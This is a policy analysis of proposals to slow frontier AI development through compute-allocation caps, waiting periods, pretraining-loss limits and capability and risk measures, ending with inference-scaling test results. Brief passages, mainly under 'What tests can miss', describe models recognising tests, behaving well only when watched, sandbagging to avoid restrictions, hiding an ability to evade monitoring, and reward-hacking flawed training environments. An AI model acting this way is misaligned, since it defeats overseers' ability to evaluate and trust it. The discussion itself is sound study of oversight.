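More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call for a slowdown in September. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

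IFP says automated research could bring dangers forward, leaving less time to prepare for them, and could reduce human oversight of the work. IFP also worries that a company's internal models might become far more capable than the ones it sells, which would give the company a large economic advantage or an edge in cyberattacks and persuasion. Moving compute from research to serving would slow the development of internal models and let more people use existing ones. It wouldn't guarantee access to the best models, though, because a company could meet a serving requirement with an older one.

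The case for sparing customers from limits is weaker if the worry is job loss, since companies replace workers by running models. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends limits on research compute to deal with catastrophic risks, but a tax on deploying very capable models to deal with mass unemployment.

IFP would push companies to move resources only once risk passes a set level, and it thinks AI might still improve much faster than it does today under this policy. It also fears that without a plan, politicians might respond to public alarm with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow research and prevent people from using the new capacity for anything else.

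### Publishing the division

The mildest proposal is to make companies publish how they divide their compute, without requiring them to change it. Anthropic says it publishes its own split because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could therefore become an important lever in a slowdown (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It expects that its figures would shift if companies coordinated on pacing. Published figures would give outsiders a reason to question a company that promised to slow down but kept using the same share of its compute for research.

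Anthropic also discusses reserving some compute for safety and limiting the share that AI research agents can use. The company already estimates both shares, which EconoTimes put at about 6% and 12% of its development compute in July.

Dean and Larsen would start with audited disclosures and then use the same categories to move compute away from what they call capabilities research. The term covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments, data generation, training, and the internal inference that supports them. They illustrate the shift with hypothetical percentages for a company before and after it.

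| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving whose outputs feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other serving | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't raise capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together fall from 66% to 20%. In the example, the other active uses gain those 46 percentage points roughly in proportion to their size, so each grows to between 2.5 and 3 times its old share.

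Serving accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 but less than a third of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, so the same limit on research would disrupt Anthropic more.

A limit like this depends on how capabilities research is defined. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that catches some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use little compute as unimportant. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because they want companies to be able to use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

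### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A regulator could instead set minimums for the uses it wants to protect and leave the rest for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. These numbers are also examples, and the group calls its proposals tentative.

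A 100% minimum for serving would amount to a pause, because a company would have to use all its chips to serve customers or leave them idle, and could not train anything. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap because regulators could impose it quickly. But it notes that companies might generate large amounts of training data before the pause began, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to serve models more efficiently.

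Under a 20% cap on research, a company could install extra chips and leave them switched off to raise the total from which the 20% is calculated. Idle chips would instead make a 70% minimum for serving harder to meet. But either rule gives a company a reason to serve customers at a loss. Under the cap, every four chips it adds for serving allow it to use one more for research.

The requirement to publish safety research is meant to spare regulators from judging which research counts as safety. A company that used this compute to make its models stronger would fund the work alone while sharing the benefit with all its competitors. But publication could also make the research less useful, because researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models and production code to keep the details from leaking. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some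 things, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would start the minimum at about 5% and raise it towards 25% if the research proved useful without adding too much capability.

The group is confident that aggressive limits would make sense once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting sooner would clearly be good, while others expect it to make little difference or help slightly. They all support trying out moderate limits now.

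The group points out that fixed shares have a drawback, which is that most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. Time is probably more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems could help with safety research. Given enough preparation, the group would prefer to have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and to limit that risk directly.

### A share of a growing total

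Any limit set as a percentage of a company's compute allows more compute in absolute terms as the company buys more chips. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. If a company uses 100 units of compute today and its chip-hours grow at that rate, its research compute would change as follows under three policies.

| | Total compute | Research with no limit (66%) | Research capped at 20% of the total | Research capped at 20 units |
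|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 66 | 20 | 20 |
| After one year | 400 | 264 | 80 | 20 |
| After two years | 1,600 | 1,056 | 320 | 20 |

After one year the company with the 20% share is using 80 units for research, 1.2 times the 66 units it used before the limit. Its research compute is still less than a third of what it would have been, so the limit does have an effect. But the effect is a delay, after which research compute grows as fast as it did before. The length of the delay is

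months of delay = 12 × ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a cut from 66%, it comes to:

| New research share | Fourfold growth a year | Threefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 months | 13 months |
| 15% | 13 months | 16 months |
| 5% | 22 months | 28 months |

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, by about a year. This is close to the 13 months in the table, but the two figures measure different things because progress depends on people and ideas as well as compute. They think a year would probably not be enough, and would use that time to set up something more durable.

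An absolute cap on research compute does not loosen as a company's total compute grows. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard limit on the total compute a company uses for research and development, with a tax below the limit that rises with use. A separate cap on individual training runs would make the main limit harder to evade. The hard limits are for dangers that might appear suddenly, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt.

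An absolute cap can cause a sudden jump in research when it ends. In the example, if a government lifted the limit after one year or two, the company with the 20% share could immediately triple its research compute. The company with the absolute cap could increase its research compute 13-fold after one year and 53-fold after two, because it kept buying chips for its customers and could switch them to research. The AI Futures Project worries about this kind of stockpile under long international agreements, whose collapse could lead to very fast progress. Raising the cap a little each year would reduce the jump but also give up some of the slowdown.

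Percentage limits and fixed caps also affect large and small companies differently. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI 615,000. Limiting research to 20% of each company's compute would allow OpenAI almost three times as much research compute as SpaceXAI, matching the ratio of their total compute. A fixed cap of 120,000 H100-equivalents would give both companies the same limit, about 7% of OpenAI's compute and 20% of SpaceXAI's. Market leaders therefore have a reason to prefer percentage limits, and smaller companies a fixed cap.

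A regulator could also lower the permitted share on a schedule. To keep research at 66 units in the example, the share would have to fall to 16.5% after one year and about 4% after two. The AI Futures Project would instead adjust the shares based on measurements of the models' capabilities. Either way, outsiders can learn little from a published percentage about how fast research is moving unless the company also publishes its total compute.

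### Amodei's principles and the waiting period

Amodei (2026) proposes slowing research by restricting when a company can use a new model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for federal legislation. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) describes what each principle would require of companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What it would require |
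|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, modelled on bank supervision |
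| Speed limit on self-improvement | A waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block models whose safety and security haven't improved to match |

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

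The legally required waiting period would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which it won't use a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones, though it exempts work on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait. Separately, postponing its next training run to January gives Anthropic at least six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

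A waiting period puts no limit on compute. The company can use as many chips as it likes for experiments, as long as its researchers work with older models. The delay is therefore shorter than the wait, and depends on how much faster research goes with the new model. If research is *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and enough work remains to outlast the wait, then

delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

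| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

So a waiting period slows research only a little when each model is slightly better at research than the last, and slows it more when AI is improving itself quickly. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its own version, which would allow companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should have less reason to oppose such a rule, since they expect it to have little effect. A share cap, by contrast, restricts compute from the first day, whether or not AI is doing the research.

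Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström imagines that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because work continues with the older model. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total at most 12 to 18 months, similar to the delay from Dean and Larsen's cap.

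Waiting periods also need a clear starting date. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post argued that it would be hard to say when a model's training ends, since developers keep adjusting models after the main run. A company might treat each adjustment as part of the old model and never start the waiting period. The commenter also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned. Anthropic's exemption for safety work partly addresses that worry, but it requires someone to decide which work is for safety.

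### Whether customers should pay for safety

Most of these proposals assume that extra safety research should take compute from capabilities research and leave customers with at least as much as before. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions this with an economic model. In the model, a laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

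Taking the compute from research gives safety work more time before each new capability arrives, but customers also wait longer for better models. Taking it from serving doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. The better choice depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid progress ended. If they would gain a lot, the delay is a large loss and the compute should come from serving. Below a certain level of gain, it makes sense to take some from research too.

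In Gan's main calculation, moving compute from customers to safety research, with more moved early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces risk are assumptions, so the results can't show how much any real policy would help. The limit on delay may also partly explain why cutting capabilities research adds so little. But the model undermines the idea that customers' compute should automatically be off limits.

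### Money, rivals and mixed research

AI companies can use revenue from serving customers to buy more chips. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 while spending less than $3 billion on compute for customers, or more than $5 of revenue for each dollar. Additional serving would probably earn less, but it would cover the cost of its chips even at a fifth of that rate. Under a 20% cap on research, a fifth of any chips the company then bought with its profits could go to research. A limit that moved compute from research to serving could therefore end up allowing more research, unless it was set as a fixed amount of compute or tightened over time.

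Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, has made an argument that supports the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says models earn most of their margin in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Ball was objecting to delays in releasing models, but the same would apply to a company that had to keep serving an ageing one. If a limit applied to all the leading companies, their models would go out of date more slowly and the margins might last, but a company limited alone would probably lose customers to its rivals.

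Companies also can't buy unlimited chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half. These developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it, but within a few years their growth may depend on how fast manufacturers make chips. A percentage limit would then loosen more slowly.

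The same estimate shows how much compute a rule for the largest developers would not cover. Much of that compute is spread among many owners, but a covered company could pay one of them to generate training data. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. An uncovered company could still do its own research, and if it used a leading company's model, that use would count as serving a customer.

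The most common objection is that another country, usually China, would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. The group also argues that American companies' security is too weak to keep their best models from being stolen, so racing ahead might help China too. If China got too close, the US could lift the limits, which is a fairly credible option because companies would still own the chips they had been using to serve customers. One weakness of the proposal is that requiring companies to serve more customers would give competitors more answers to train on.

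Safety research can also make models more capable. For example, a technique that makes a coding agent follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25% for published safety research would add as much to capability as another 5% for capabilities research, raising the effective amount of capabilities research from 5% to 10%. If the spillover were twice as large, the effective amount would be 15%. Dean and Larsen avoid this problem by counting mixed research as capabilities research, but then safety teams have to compete with everyone else for compute under the cap.

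Gan finds little downside to committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. The size of this spillover therefore matters to both the floor and the cap, and nobody has measured it well. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that recent evidence favours limits on research compute, but that evidence covers the whole research budget and doesn't separate out safety work.

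The American government may also lack the power to impose any of these limits soon. The AI Futures Project believes the government could require pacing now with little preparation. A reader replied that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and that the Defense Production Act, one possible basis, exists to make factories produce more. This reader expected a new law and its regulations to take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Companies could publish their compute allocation without a new law, but a company that voluntarily limits its research takes the risk that its competitors won't.

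## The view that capability should be measured instead of compute

Compute thresholds, spending triggers and research caps all use computing power, or the money spent on it, as a stand-in for danger. Some researchers think no way of counting or dividing compute will track danger closely enough, and that rules should depend on what models can do.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made this argument in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted because they ignore gains made while a model is running and assume a stable link between training compute and capability. Hooker also argued that a model trained with more compute can be less risky than one trained with less.

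Training methods have since changed in ways that support this argument. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. By 2025, the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Even at tenfold every five months, reasoning training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in a little over a year, so any fixed rule for combining the two would soon be out of date.

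Later critics disagree about what should replace compute. Ansari describes Watson's proposal to weigh several sources of capability together, including inference. Pistillo and colleagues would keep compute thresholds but add capability tests and monitoring after release. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on a single number, which neither of these approaches provides.

### A limit based on predicting text

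OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested comparing developers by their models' pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

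loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here are two invented models predicting the last three words of Raschka's sentence:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to "really" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability given to "like" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability given to "chocolate" | 0.4 | 0.5 |
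| Loss (log-perplexity) | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Model B is the better predictor. Its perplexity of 2.0 means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, compared with almost three for Model A.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

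*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, under which developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not go beyond one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when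 it should start. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since called for a series of limits, with safeguards required before each step.

Unlike a FLOP count, a loss limit accounts for better pre-training methods. If a company finds a method that is six times as efficient, it can build a stronger model with the same number of operations. Its compute total doesn't change, but its loss falls, so it gets closer to the limit. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered loss a much better measure than compute alone for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

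### What a loss limit would miss

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their overall ability, measured with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

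| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A compute threshold could have led to the same mistake, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs in 2024. This is a real example of the problem Hooker described, at least for capability.

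*Don't Worry About the Vase* finds the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have nearly the same loss. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Such a limit would matter more now, because loss has started falling quickly again.

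Kaplan also thinks companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but a subtler trick could be enough. Suppose a developer trains a model with a loss of 0.75 to give one token in every hundred, perhaps a formatting mark that users don't need, a probability of one in a million. The loss rises to about 0.88, roughly GPT-4.5's score.

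Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear. For instance, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would make its loss hard to compare with other models'.

Differences in how companies split text into tokens are easier to deal with. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model from each company predicts a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If OpenAI's model splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If Anthropic's splits it into 160, its loss per token is 0.65, and it appears to have passed the window where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Dividing by the number of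 characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. OpenAI employees replied that adjustments like this aren't difficult, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test text.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, says Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment rewards cheating, training in it makes cheating more likely. This objection seems stronger than the one about gaming, because a company could obey the limit honestly and still end up with a more dangerous model.

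A loss limit also doesn't reduce research compute. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues worry that unused discoveries would pile up. Other countries could steal them, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended, much as a company under a research cap could switch its customers' chips to research. They would therefore combine the limit with restrictions on pre-training research.

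Larsen and colleagues also think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still favour the proposal because it would gain some time and create a standard that companies could improve.

### Measuring the finished model

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but also measure a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's proposed waiting period between training a model and using it to build the next. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and keep working with outside evaluators. Kaplan describes the existing evidence as preliminary.

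Overall capability is hard to measure with any single test, because models eventually reach the top score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. The practical maximum is about 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a regulatory limit set at 95% would never have restricted any model.

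A combined index avoids this by adding harder tests as models improve. But it mainly ranks models, and a ten-point gain may not add the same amount of danger at every level. An average can also hide a dangerous speciality. A model that is excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else could score lower than a good general assistant, so a regulator would still need separate tests for biological and cyber abilities.

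Companies could also train on the tests. The AI Futures Project would reduce this problem by including some private benchmarks and letting outsiders test models that companies use only internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model available to the public, and a rule that required tests only at release would not have covered it.

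### Limiting risk directly

The AI Futures Project regards both compute and capability as imperfect proxies for risk, so it would eventually prefer to limit risk itself, for example to 1% existential risk per month for each company.

The limit in that example is much looser than it sounds. A company that stayed exactly at the limit would create a risk of about 11% over a year. If five companies did so and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 45%. A workable limit would have to be far lower, or apply to the whole industry at once, and assessors would then have to distinguish between very small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

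A risk limit rewards companies for reducing risk in any way they can. A company could use algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, and could build a more capable model if it had strong evidence that the model was safe. A cap on compute or capability offers neither incentive. But the AI Futures Project warns that risk estimates would be subjective, so the system would depend heavily on a competent and well-meaning government. Assessors would also have to work out when a company was using AI to automate research, which brings back some of the difficulty of classifying uses of compute.

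### What tests can miss

A test result is a minimum, because a model may be able to do more than the tester got it to do. Scores rise when testers let the model use more inference, and they also depend on its tools. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them. A regulator who tests a model without tools could therefore underestimate what the product customers buy can do.

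Some models also show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in writing about how its answers will be graded. OpenAI later added a warning that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as their loss falls, and today's methods of checking their alignment to work less well.

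A model's ability to notice that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. Noticing a test doesn't help a model solve a difficult maths problem, so a high score is still good evidence of ability. But a model could behave well only when it thought someone was watching, or do badly on purpose when a high score would lead to restrictions. The ability to evade monitoring seems the most vulnerable of Kaplan's measures, since a model that was very good at it might also hide that ability.

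### Deciding which models to test

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still argue that regulators need a measure that is easy to obtain early to decide which models to test. By the time anyone can test a finished model, someone may already have stolen it, or the company may already have used it internally. Epoch AI and its DeepMind co-authors expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute. Ansari, who wants more rules for inference, also considers compute thresholds useful for initial screening.

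| Measure | When a regulator can have it | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Records of chips and hours |
| Pretraining loss | Once pre-training is under way | The model, a shared test text and access to training code |
| Tests of abilities | After training | The finished model, tools and a large inference budget |
| Assessed risk | After a detailed review | Access to the company's staff, models and security |

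After estimating a model's training compute, a regulator could use its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, to help decide whether to run full capability tests. Kaplan says that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and it is very cheap to measure. Running a million tokens through a model with a trillion parameters takes about 2×10¹⁸ operations, or roughly two H100-hours at 30% utilisation, which costs about $4. A regulator could ask every developer above a fairly low compute threshold for this figure, then test any model that predicted text unusually well for the compute it had used. That would catch some efficient developers that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses. It wouldn't catch a model that owed its abilities mainly to reinforcement learning, or one whose developer was below the lower threshold.

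## How much capability extra inference buys

More inference compute often raises a finished model's scores, but no law in force counts it towards the model's total compute. Whether this matters depends on how much capability the extra inference adds and which danger the law is meant to prevent.

### Better answers and more copies

Extra inference can go into one task or into more tasks. With more compute for one task, a model can reason for longer, test its work and start again after a mistake. With more tasks, a company gets more copies of the model, each as capable as before. On a fixed set of chips, better answers mean fewer copies:

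number of tasks = total inference compute ÷ compute per task

Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run millions of copies of it. Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if the model needs 100 times as much inference per task to reach the same standard, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A company that expected to run a million copies could run only 10,000.

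Compute per task matters most for dangers that need one excellent piece of work, such as breaking into a well-protected network, and total inference for dangers that come from volume, such as an automated workforce that replaces employees, defrauds thousands of people or speeds up AI research. These dangers overlap when an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

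### Trading training for inference

Developers can often reach the same performance with less training and more inference, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* relies on Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 survey of the techniques that make this possible. The table converts four of the survey's estimates into multiples. The last column divides the logarithm of the training multiple by the logarithm of the inference multiple, which gives the value of a tenfold increase in inference relative to a tenfold increase in training.

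| Technique | Training compute it can replace, at most | Extra inference required | Weight of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating many answers that are cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 0.5 |
| Generating many answers that are expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 0.7 |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40 times | 40 times | 1 |
| Using a larger model trained on less data | 16 times | 5 times | 1.7 |

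Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that each technique saves about a factor of ten in training or inference and costs somewhat more than a factor of ten in the other. Ord suggests a similar rule, with a weight of 0.7:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times the normal inference. The extra inference is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and each adds 0.7 to the exponent. Since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, the model would perform like one trained with about 6×10²⁶ operations, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. A model below every threshold in force would then perform like one well above California's.

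Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose that regulators use a measure of the same kind:

C = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

They call it straightforward but imperfect, and don't give values for *a* and *b*. Suppose inference counts half as much as training, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. Using 100 times more inference adds two orders of magnitude, which are worth one order of magnitude of training. A 10²⁵ model then matches a 10²⁶ model that uses the normal amount of inference. The result depends heavily on the weight:

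| Weight of inference | Extra inference that offsets ten times less training | What a 10²⁵ model matches with 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10²⁶ |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 2.5×10²⁶ |
| 1 | 10 times | 10²⁷ |

A company could trade training for inference to stay under a training threshold on a few hard tasks, but doing so for every customer would greatly increase its total compute. Epoch AI shows that a company needs the least total compute for a given level of performance when it divides that compute between training and inference in proportion to how well each substitutes for the other. At a weight of 0.5, the best split is two-thirds training and one-third inference. Suppose that split has a company train a model with 3×10²⁶ operations and serve it with 1.5×10²⁶ over its lifetime. To keep training at 10²⁶ without lowering quality, the company would need nine times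 as much inference, and its total would rise from 4.5×10²⁶ to 1.45×10²⁷. If only 1% of the work needed the higher quality, the extra inference would be 1.2×10²⁵.

These formulas assume that the exchange rate stays the same however much inference a user adds. Ord warned in 2025 that many techniques reach a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. Later experiments have measured where these plateaus occur.

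### What happens when testers raise the budget

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has done much of this work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five tests. When a model's working history got too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts the software told it whether each answer was right.

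The table shows the average gain from the top of the usual budget range to the new limit. The budgets rose by very different factors, so the last column gives the gain for each tenfold increase, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | New budget, tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
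| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench shows almost no gain in the fourth column only because the budget rose by little more than a third. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, because the team used only twelve problems and the gain varied by about plus or minus 11 points across models.

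The scores count an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, even when the model could not identify which one. On most tests, scores were lower when the team counted only the first or last answer. Counting any right answer is a fair way to measure hacking, where an attacker learns at once whether a break-in worked, but it is less fair for medicine, where nobody tells the doctor which of several answers was correct.

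The way a model uses its tokens also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. Splitting the tokens this way raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Two people who use the same number of tokens can therefore get quite different results, which any formula based on total inference would not reflect.

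### Hacking at rising budgets

The results most relevant to regulation come from hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Each doubling of AISI's budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change a judgement about whether it is dangerous.

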